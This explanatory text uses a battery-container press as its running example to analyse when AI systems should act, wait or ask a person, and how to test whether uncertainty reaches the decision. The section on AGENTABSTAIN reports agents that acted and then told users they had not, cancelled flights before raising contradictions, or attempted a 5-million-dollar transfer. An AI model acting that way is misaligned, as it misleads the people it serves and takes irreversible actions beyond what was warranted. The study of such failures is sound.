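The saving calculated above requires the second scan to catch 99 percent of the unsafe containers that got good scores the first time. It may catch a far smaller share of those than of unsafe containers in general.

In the worst case, a thick casing hides the same battery from both scans, so every unsafe container that passed the first scan also passes the second. If the yard still trusts the 99 percent figure and crushes whatever passes, its average loss rises to 14.9, which is more than if it had crushed everything without a second scan.

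Even a much smaller overlap in errors can make the second scan not worth its cost. Once that scan misses more than 8 percent of the unsafe containers, holding every container is cheaper. Above 12 percent, even a free scan is useless, because the probability that a container is safe after passing is still below 0.98. The yard should therefore pay for a check that fails for different reasons, such as a gas sensor or a person opening the lid, before paying for a sharper image from the same scanner.

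### Waiting for information

Holding a container can also be worthwhile because the yard will have more information later. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed a similar choice, in which a developer could build on natural land now or leave the decision for later. Building now gives up the chance to decide with better information, so its expected benefit has to cover that loss as well. This holds even for someone who has no dislike of risk and cares only about the average outcome.

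Suppose a container has a probability of 0.985 of being safe, and the only other option today is to hold it for hand inspection at a cost of 2. Crushing costs 1.5 on average, so the yard should crush it. But suppose a repaired gas sensor will arrive tomorrow and settle the question, and storing the container overnight costs 0.3. Waiting then costs 0.3 plus a 0.015 chance of an inspection, or 0.33 in all. If $w$ is the cost of waiting for a conclusive answer, the yard should crush today only if

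$$p > 1 - \frac{w}{L-c},$$

which is 0.997 here.

This is a reason to wait only if new information is coming. If no sensor is on its way, another night in storage adds 0.3 to the total cost and changes nothing else.

Delay can also do irreversible harm. Uber's one-second delay before braking in Tempe was an unsafe default because the car kept moving while the software waited. In the yard, if a container next to a smouldering pile has a 5 percent chance of causing a loss of 100 while it waits, the expected loss from holding it is 7, and the probability required for crushing falls to 0.93. A designer should work out what can happen during a hold before making it the fallback.

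### When the yard has only an interval

Belief and plausibility, or several assumptions about dependence, may give a range of probabilities instead of one. If the whole range is on one side of 0.98, the decision is clear. If it is not, the yard needs a further rule. It could assume the worst probability in the range, or use the pignistic value, which for a yes-or-no question is the midpoint between belief and plausibility:

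| Range for "safe" | Average cost of crushing at the worst value | Worst-case rule | Midpoint | Pignistic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.888 to 0.987 | 11.2 | Hold | 0.938 | Hold |
| 0.970 to 0.999 | 3.0 | Hold | 0.985 | Crush |
| 0.985 to 0.999 | 1.5 | Crush | 0.992 | Crush |

The top row is the container with the new gas sensor. The rules disagree only about the container in the middle row. Under the pignistic rule, the yard crushes it, because the rule splits the unknown part of the range evenly between safe and unsafe, though nobody has measured that split. If the true probability of safety is 0.97 and the yard applies the rule to 1,000 such containers, it will crush about 30 unsafe ones, not the 15 or 16 expected from the midpoint. The errors don't average out across containers, because they all come from the same unmeasured split.

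Holding whenever the range straddles the requirement gives the same answers as the worst-case rule, provided the loss from holding is known. If that loss could be anywhere from 2 to 30, the worst-case rule would mean crushing the middle container, because the worst-case loss is 3 from crushing and 30 from holding. Holding in every doubtful case would then be the riskier policy.

Worst-case reasoning can stop a yard from ever acting. With a new sensor and no records, belief in "safe" starts near zero, and every container goes to hand inspection. For a press, this is probably acceptable for a few months, since the yard also learns from each inspection how reliable the sensor is. A range that straddles 0.98 is also a good sign that a check would be worthwhile, because better information could move the container to either side of that threshold.

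### Robots that ask for help

For a robot, this decision is often whether to ask a person. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) built KnowNo, a system for robots that take instructions in everyday language. If a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the counter, it should ask which one.

In KnowNo, a language model proposes four next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability, and conformal prediction keeps those above a cutoff that the researchers set with about 400 labelled examples. The robot carries out the remaining option if there is only one, and asks a person if there are several. Provided the person always answers correctly, the robot can choose wrongly only when the right option is missing from the set, so the conformal guarantee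 also applies to the choice of step. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on the lowest score in the sequence, which extends the guarantee to the full plan.

| Task | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help | Completed without any help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food over several steps | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of runs | 38% |
| Single tasks in a kitchen | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks | 51% |

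A simpler method, which added options until their probabilities reached a set total, asked for help about 14 percentage points more often to achieve the same share of right plans. But in the kitchen, KnowNo's task completion rate fell nine points short of its target, even though it chose the right plan often enough. Ren and colleagues explain that the guarantee assumes the text given to the model describes the scene correctly and the robot can execute the step. KnowNo can therefore handle an ambiguous instruction, but it would not detect a misread label on a gas cylinder.

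The trigger for asking also doesn't depend on the stakes. If both options stay in the set, the system asks a question whether it is choosing between two sodas or two bowls, though only the metal bowl could start a fire. A target of 85 percent success also allows three failures in twenty, and nothing prevents those three from including serious ones.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce how many questions the robot asks. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model to produce smaller sets, then calibrates it in the usual way, which preserves the guarantee. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) attributes over-asking to poorly chosen scores. In its method, the model lists what the person might have meant, such as the left or the right hole for a block, and gives each possibility a probability before judging the robot's options.

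*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets the threshold for calling an expert by running whole tasks and counting failures, because one doubtful movement can affect everything after it. This change matters more for irreversible actions. The threshold then also accounts for errors in perception and movement. For a press, however, the most informative runs end in an explosion, so the yard would have to collect them in simulation or with harmless dummies.

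### Uncertain and fixed facts in simulated stacking

Wu and Yu give one of the few direct comparisons between planning with scores and planning with fixed facts. Their robot-stacking system, which plans with scores, succeeded in 88 percent of 50 simulated trials on a task with five household objects and two required stacks. A system that planned with fixed facts succeeded in 70 percent.

That gap of 18 points doesn't measure the value of keeping scores, because the two systems used different perception networks. The other results from the same test help to break it down:

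| System | Success |
|---|---|
| Wu and Yu's system | 88% |
| The same system without extra looks | 78% |
| Another network (PrediNet), with scores | 78% |
| Two other networks, fixed facts | 70% and 72% |
| Planners given the true facts, two versions | 86% and 94% |

Removing the extra looks accounts for 10 of the 18 points. The remaining 8 could come from the scores, the network or chance. Wu and Yu describe the two planners given true facts in almost the same words, yet their results also differ by 8 points, so a gap of that size means little. Even the 10-point gap is only 44 successes against 39. If the trials were independent, chance would produce a difference that large nearly one time in five, although Wu and Yu report a significant result from a paired test.

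They do report a cleaner comparison, in which removing the probabilities from their own system lowered success by 12 percent. But they give no details of that test, and the same list gives a 15 percent loss from removing extra looks, while their tables show 4.7 and 10. The evidence supports looking again when a score is low, but it is much weaker on how much the scores help by themselves.

Their choice of threshold also shows why success rates are a poor guide for irreversible actions. On the main tasks, success peaked at 90.7 percent with a planning threshold of 0.7. It fell to 78 percent at 0.9, where the robot took three extra looks per task instead of about one. The benchmark scores a robot that never finishes the same as one that builds the wrong stack. For the press, never finishing has a loss of 2 and a wrong action has a loss of 100, so its best threshold is far higher.

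Repeated looks may also reduce uncertainty too little to justify their cost. In the simulation, each look reduced the system's own measure of uncertainty by about 29 percent. If scans at the press reduced a risk of 0.143 at that rate, the yard would need six scans to get it below 0.02. Those scans would cost 3, which is more than the cost of holding.

### Agents that should have stopped

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents built on language models can tell when not to act. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In one task of each pair, the agent should go ahead. The other task differs by one change, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or contradictory records, and the agent should refuse or ask. An agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

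Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, getting 59.5 percent of the pairs right, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4 percent. The average was 45.7 percent. Models did much better when they should act (80.6 percent) than when they should stop (59.1 percent). Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, with about 28 percent of pairs right, which is a concern for any agent that has to reconcile two sensors or two documents.

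The models were also no more careful when more was at stake. They stopped correctly in 58.5 percent of the tasks that would have changed something and 61.8 percent of those that only asked for information. When the warning sign appeared during the task, 74 percent of the failures came after the agent had received it in a tool's reply, so in those cases the uncertainty reached the agent but did not change its action.

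In 2.6 percent of the runs where it should have stopped, the agent acted and then told the user that it had not. GPT-5.1 did this about 10 percent of the time on tasks that change something. When a user asked to cancel a flight and rebook under contradictory conditions, seven models cancelled the flight before raising the contradiction. Three models attempted a transfer of 5 million dollars, which failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money. Lin and colleagues make the general point that a confidence score on an agent's final answer comes too late. In the flight example, the models needed to raise their doubt before cancelling.

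Liu and colleagues ran these tests in the spring of 2026, and every major developer they covered has since released stronger models, so the scores do not establish a limit on current agents. Whether newer models stop more reliably is hard to predict from their general ability, because the trend differed between developers. Successive Claude and Gemini models had improved at stopping by 13 and 22 points, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models had become better at acting but worse at stopping.

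### Equal risk, different consequences

Whether an agent should act depends on how bad an error would be as well as how likely it is. Suppose the office's agent is 95 percent sure that it has the right customer. If a mistaken permanent deletion is a loss of 100, deleting has an average loss of 5. Holding the form has a loss of only 2, so the agent should hold it.

Now suppose the database can hide a record for 30 days before erasing it. If someone notices a wrong deletion in time, restoring the record costs 1. If staff or customers catch nine mistakes in ten, a mistake costs

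$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 100 = 10.9$$

on average. The required probability falls from 0.98 to 0.82, and the agent can go ahead. If they catch only half, the requirement goes back up to 0.96. An undo button is therefore worth only as much as the chance that someone will discover a reason to press it.

Staged commitment applies the same idea to a whole task by putting the recoverable steps first and the irreversible one last. The travel agent should reserve the new seat before cancelling the old one. The yard could weigh the container and test the air inside before the press moves. Each stage has to produce new evidence and be harmless itself. Closing the press halfway isn't harmless, because even light pressure can pierce a battery.

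These precautions have drawbacks. The traveller may pay for two seats for an hour. Hiding a record before deleting it leaves personal data on the office's disks for a month after the customer asked for its removal. Working in stages also takes time and doesn't catch every mistake. An office with 1,000 records to delete might start with ten and wait for complaints. That will usually reveal a fault that affects every record, but if 1 percent of the deletions are wrong, a batch of ten has only about a 10 percent chance of including one.

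### Human approval

Approval by a person is best treated as another look, with its own price and error rates. Suppose a supervisor at the yard reviews each container on a screen, which is cheaper than opening it. A review costs 0.2, and the supervisor approves 98 percent of the safe containers. For containers with a 0.857 probability of being safe, the average cost depends heavily on how many unsafe ones the supervisor catches:

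| Unsafe containers caught | Average cost with approval | Cost of holding them all |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.66 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.92 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.32 | 2 |

A supervisor who catches 80 percent makes things worse, because the yard crushes containers that it would otherwise have opened. Such a rate is plausible if the supervisor sees only the image that misled the scanner, labelled "safe". The operator in the Tempe test car was also supposed to catch the software's mistakes.

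Frequent requests probably make this worse. KnowNo asked for help in 92 percent of its food-sorting runs, and someone who answers hundreds of routine questions a day may stop reading them. The expected-cost rule helps by reserving questions for cases where an answer could change a high-stakes decision. *Designing for Doubt*, as Liu and colleagues describe it, takes a similar approach. A checkpoint blocks a tool call when the instruction is incomplete, the facts are unverified or the agent lacks authority, then sends the case for clarification, a limited check or a handover to a person.

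A request that shows the smudged digit, both candidate numbers and the names on the two records lets a clerk spot the mistake in seconds, whereas one that reads only "Delete customer 40718?" encourages approval. The approval should name the record and the evidence it covers, and it should expire. Otherwise an agent could use a clerk's approval from the morning to delete a record that has changed since.

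## Testing whether uncertainty reaches the decision

A yard with a calibrated scanner, a correct rule and a careful supervisor can still crush containers it should have held if one part of the system fails to pass the probabilities to the next. Testing each part separately would not reveal this, so engineers need to test the whole system, with the press motor disconnected. For each container, they record the probability that reaches the decision and the action the system would have taken.

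### Degrade the input

The first test takes the image of a container that the system correctly clears and makes it steadily worse. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) gives a simple schedule that blacks out the top half of the image, then the bottom-left quarter as well, then the rest.

The last stage, a black image, has a known correct answer. The image is equally likely whatever the container holds, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability should return to the base rate. In the yard where 30 percent of containers hold batteries, the probability of "no battery" should fall to 0.70 and the press should not run. Fauzan and Surya ran a similar check with a plain grey image. Qwen3-VL-2B named the hidden object correctly 26 percent of the time, about what guessing would achieve, but its average internal confidence was still 0.82.

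If the press would still close, the records show where the uncertainty disappeared:

| Perception model's probability | Probability at the decision | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Perception model |
| Falls | Unchanged | A handoff |
| Falls | Falls below 0.98 | Decision rule |

The damage to the image has to be severe enough to cause errors. Ferdous tried six kinds of degradation, and only darkness reduced Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy below 87 percent. A test that used only blur would have revealed little. Intermediate levels matter too, because a real camera rarely goes completely black. For *MedQ-Deg*, a benchmark of medical images, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists set two levels for each kind of damage. The milder level left the diagnostic features intact, and the harsher one made diagnosis difficult but still possible. Across 40 models, overconfidence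 generally grew as image quality fell.

In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) tracked individual medical images that a model had classified correctly and confidently, adding blur or noise in steps until each image was black. They looked for the step at which confident, correct answers became no more common than correct answers from a model that always gives the same answer. At that step, the medical model MedGemma still answered in 16 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the dataset and the type of damage, although it could have abstained. Some of those answers may have rested on real evidence, because the step was identified for the group of images, not for each one.

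Engineers should also show the system an object that was missing from its training images, such as a hydrogen tank. The probability of "none of these" should rise, and the press should not run. An agent can face the same problem when an instruction doesn't fit the scene. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave robot planners 6,069 instructions they should not have carried out, such as handing over a rubber duck when none was in view. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, held back on 39.0 percent. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview held back on 16.5 percent, but better prompting raised that to 93.6 percent.

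Every instruction in that benchmark called for restraint, so a robot that never moved would have scored 100 percent. The yard's tests should therefore include unambiguous scans of safe containers, to check that the system still clears them.

### Replace the probabilities with fixed facts

For the second test, engineers run the same recorded scans through the system twice, changing only what the perception stage passes to symbolic inference. In one run it passes probabilities, and in the other it passes facts that scored above 0.90. Workers then open every container.

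Suppose that 600 of 1,000 containers have a calibrated joint probability of 0.995 of being safe, and 400 have 0.90. With the press losses of 100 for crushing an unsafe container and 2 for holding any container, the expected results are:

| Version | Crushed | Unsafe and crushed | Held | Right choices | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed facts | 1,000 | 43 | 0 | 957 | 4,300 |
| Probabilities | 600 | 3 | 400 | 637 | 1,100 |

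The version with fixed facts makes far more right choices but incurs almost four times the loss. A higher success rate can therefore accompany a worse overall result, so there is reason for caution about the 12 percent drop in task success that Wu and Yu report from removing probabilities.

The version with fixed facts should also be tested at its best threshold. If the three conditions are independent and equally likely, each has a probability of about 0.998 in the first group and 0.965 in the second. A threshold of 0.99 would separate the groups and reduce the cost to the same 1,100. The yard could then run its press rule on fixed facts with a stricter threshold. The probabilities would still matter if other rules used the same facts with more conditions or different losses.

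### Duplicate a report

The third test enters image 48213 twice. In a component that applies Bayes' rule to tagged evidence, the probability should not change at all.

An agent that reads text has no such formula to inspect, so engineers have to observe its answers. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, used claims about invented people, which no model could check from memory. After one report of a false claim, Llama 3.2 accepted 6 percent and phi4 21 percent. After three identical reports under different outlets' names, they accepted 71 and 90 percent. Ten copies had less effect than three, so it is worth testing several numbers of copies. A note that all the reports were reprints of one story stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro from accepting any of the claims but made no significant difference to the two smaller models.

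The test should include reworded copies. Metales and colleagues' duplicate detector matched 92 percent of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the versions that language models had rewritten.

The test should also start from a doubtful case. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93 percent of the false claims after a single report, so copies of that report could raise the rate only slightly. *GraphEcho* (2026) starts with one piece of evidence for a claim and one against, then adds four restatements of the supporting piece and measures how far the decision shifts.

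*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) uses two checks on language models that assess medical claims. The first tests whether a model avoids counting a second report of the same trial as independent confirmation. A model could pass that check by ignoring every second report, so the other tests whether it counts a report of a separate trial as independent confirmation.

Many real reports are neither copies nor fully independent. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much such reports should count. In their model, a source issues three reports, each with a 65 percent chance of being right. If all three agree and the statement had even odds beforehand, their weights give these probabilities:

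| Correlation between the reports' errors | Probability that the statement is true |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.65 |

Telling a model to count each source once is right only in the case shown in the last row. When the errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed that instruction in all 744 cases, and their average squared distance from the correct probability rose by 0.044. A model's compliance is therefore poor evidence that the instruction helps. Shao and colleagues suggest comparing the model's Brier scores on labelled cases with and without the instruction.

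### Introduce a common fault

The fourth test damages something that several components share, such as the lens that the three battery detectors look through. This lens is dirty 5 percent of the time. All three detectors miss the same battery about once in a million scans when the lens is clean, but about 53 percent of the time when it is dirty.

Engineers can collect 100 dirty scans from 100 containers with batteries if they smear the lens on purpose, whereas waiting for it to get dirty by itself would take about 2,000 containers. They then multiply the joint error rate on the dirty scans, 0.53, by the frequency of the fault, 0.05, which gives about 0.027. If maintenance records show that the lens is dirty twice as often, this figure doubles. A system passes if it detects the fault and holds, or if the joint probability it reports matches the observed errors.

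AI agents may share a model, a document collection or a tool. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that replacing a tool's result with an arbitrary wrong value can miss the most dangerous case, a wrong answer that the receiving model already finds plausible. To test the office's form agent, engineers should change one easily confused digit of the customer number rather than replace the whole number with 99999, which almost any check would catch.

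Engineers can only introduce faults they have thought of, so a good result says nothing about a shared cause that nobody suspected.

### Score the decision

To check calibration at the decision, engineers group the containers by the probability the system gave to the conclusion "this container is safe to crush" and compare each group with what workers find inside. They need to do this even if the three separate facts are well calibrated.

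The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if container $i$ was safe and 0 if it wasn't. Lower is better. A calibrated system that gives every container 0.95 scores 0.0475, while one that could tell every safe container from every unsafe one would score 0.

The Brier score doesn't account for the cost of mistakes. Suppose a group of containers is safe 96 percent of the time, but the system gives them a 0.99 probability of being safe. The error adds only 0.0009 to the group's Brier score, but it puts the containers over the 0.98 threshold, so the press crushes them at an average cost of 4 when holding them would have cost 2. The yard should therefore also total the realised cost of its actions. Because one crushed cylinder costs as much as 50 holds, that total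 is noisy, and the yard should report it alongside the number of serious errors.

Scoring also requires outcomes for both choices, holding a container and clearing it for crushing. Workers open the held containers, but if a cleared container contained a battery that didn't ignite when crushed, nobody may find out. The yard therefore has to open a random sample of cleared containers before crushing them.

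### Calibration at checkpoints

An agent may take its irreversible action halfway through a run, so Lin and colleagues propose asking it at each step, or checkpoint, how likely the whole task is to succeed. They compare each forecast with its run's final outcome and calculate the expected calibration error over the checkpoints of all runs.

Pooling all the checkpoints can hide large errors. Suppose an agent forecasts a 0.70 chance of success at each of 100 early checkpoints and 100 late ones. If 90 of the early checkpoints and 50 of the late ones belong to successful runs, the pooled fraction is 70 percent and the measure is zero, even though the agent was far too confident late in its runs.

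Lin and colleagues found late overconfidence in all four of their main experiments. The gaps below are the average forecast minus the success rate, so positive numbers mean overconfidence:

| Model | Task | Step limit | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Multi-step questions | 6 | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Multi-step questions | 6 | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Simulated household | 50 | −0.12 | +0.42 |
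| Llama-3.1-8B | Simulated household | 50 | +0.30 | +0.83 |

Gemini's late figure rests on only 13 checkpoints. Recalibrating all of Qwen2.5-32B's forecasts together reduced its pooled error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late gaps almost unchanged. Recalibration also reduced Llama's pooled error to almost zero, but only by making its forecasts nearly constant. Llama's original forecasts were misleading because they tended to be higher in runs that failed. The recalibrated ones separated failing runs from successful ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.50), even though the Brier score improved from 0.595 to 0.098.

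In the household runs where Qwen3.5-9B made a mistake, the first mistake came about a third of the way through, well before the late checkpoints. The model's average confidence in that action was 0.86, and only a tenth of those runs succeeded. The checkpoint just before the deletion matters most for the office's agent, so engineers should score it separately. They should also treat each run as one case when they calculate a margin of error, because all its checkpoints share one outcome.

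### How many clean cases are enough

If a system fails with probability $r$ in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-r)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of $r$ that makes this chance 0.05:

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Each failure during the test raises the number of trials required:

| Failures seen | Trials to show a rate below 2 percent | Trials to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
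|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 150 | about 30,000 |
| 1 | about 240 | about 47,000 |
| 2 | about 310 | about 63,000 |

For the press, each container that the system clears is one trial, because the limit of 0.02 applies to cleared containers. Scanning 15 containers ten times each does not produce 150 independent trials. If engineers retrain the model after a failure, they have a new system and must restart the count.

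A yard that clears 100 containers a day could run 150 trials in two days, but 30,000 trials would take 300 working days, and the yard may have replaced its scanner by then. Even the short test is hard to pass, because a system with a true failure rate of 1 percent, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 150 trials without a failure.

### What simulation and near misses add

Simulation can supply the missing numbers, and it lets engineers test the system with gas cylinders, fires and several faults at once without hurting anyone. Failures in simulation are usually worth investigating, but 30,000 runs without a failure bound the failure rate only for the objects and faults that the simulator contains, in the proportions its designers chose.

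Near misses happen in the real yard and are more common than accidents. Suppose the system clears 3,000 containers, and a last gas check stops 12 of them. If that check catches 90 percent of unsafe containers, about 13 were unsafe and about one got through. This estimate depends on the 90 percent catch rate, which can't be calculated from near-miss reports because they include only the containers that the check caught. Reports can also drop because workers have stopped filing them.

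### Signs of failure in the logs

Some faults leave traces in the logs before any accident:

| Sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of exactly 1 just before an action | A component stored a fact |
| Two pieces of evidence with the same image number | Double counting |
| "None of these" never gets the highest probability | The model forces unknown objects into known labels |
| The system clears a held container without a new observation | It repeated the check until it passed |

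Confidence that only rises is another warning sign. In a calibrated system, new evidence can raise or lower a probability, but the average probability afterwards equals the probability before. For example, when containers have a 0.857 probability of being safe, the second scan raises it to 0.998 for about 816 in 1,000 and lowers it to 0.23 for the other 184, so the average is still 0.857. If an agent's logs contain many small rises in confidence and no falls to balance them, the agent is probably treating its own notes as new evidence.

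A 100% approval rate is also suspicious. If clerks review 500 deletion requests, each with a stated 0.95 probability of being correct, about 25 should be wrong. If the clerks have approved all 500, either the requests were better than their probabilities implied or the clerks have stopped checking. The office can find out which by adding a few requests for dummy records that it knows are wrong and counting how many the clerks refuse.
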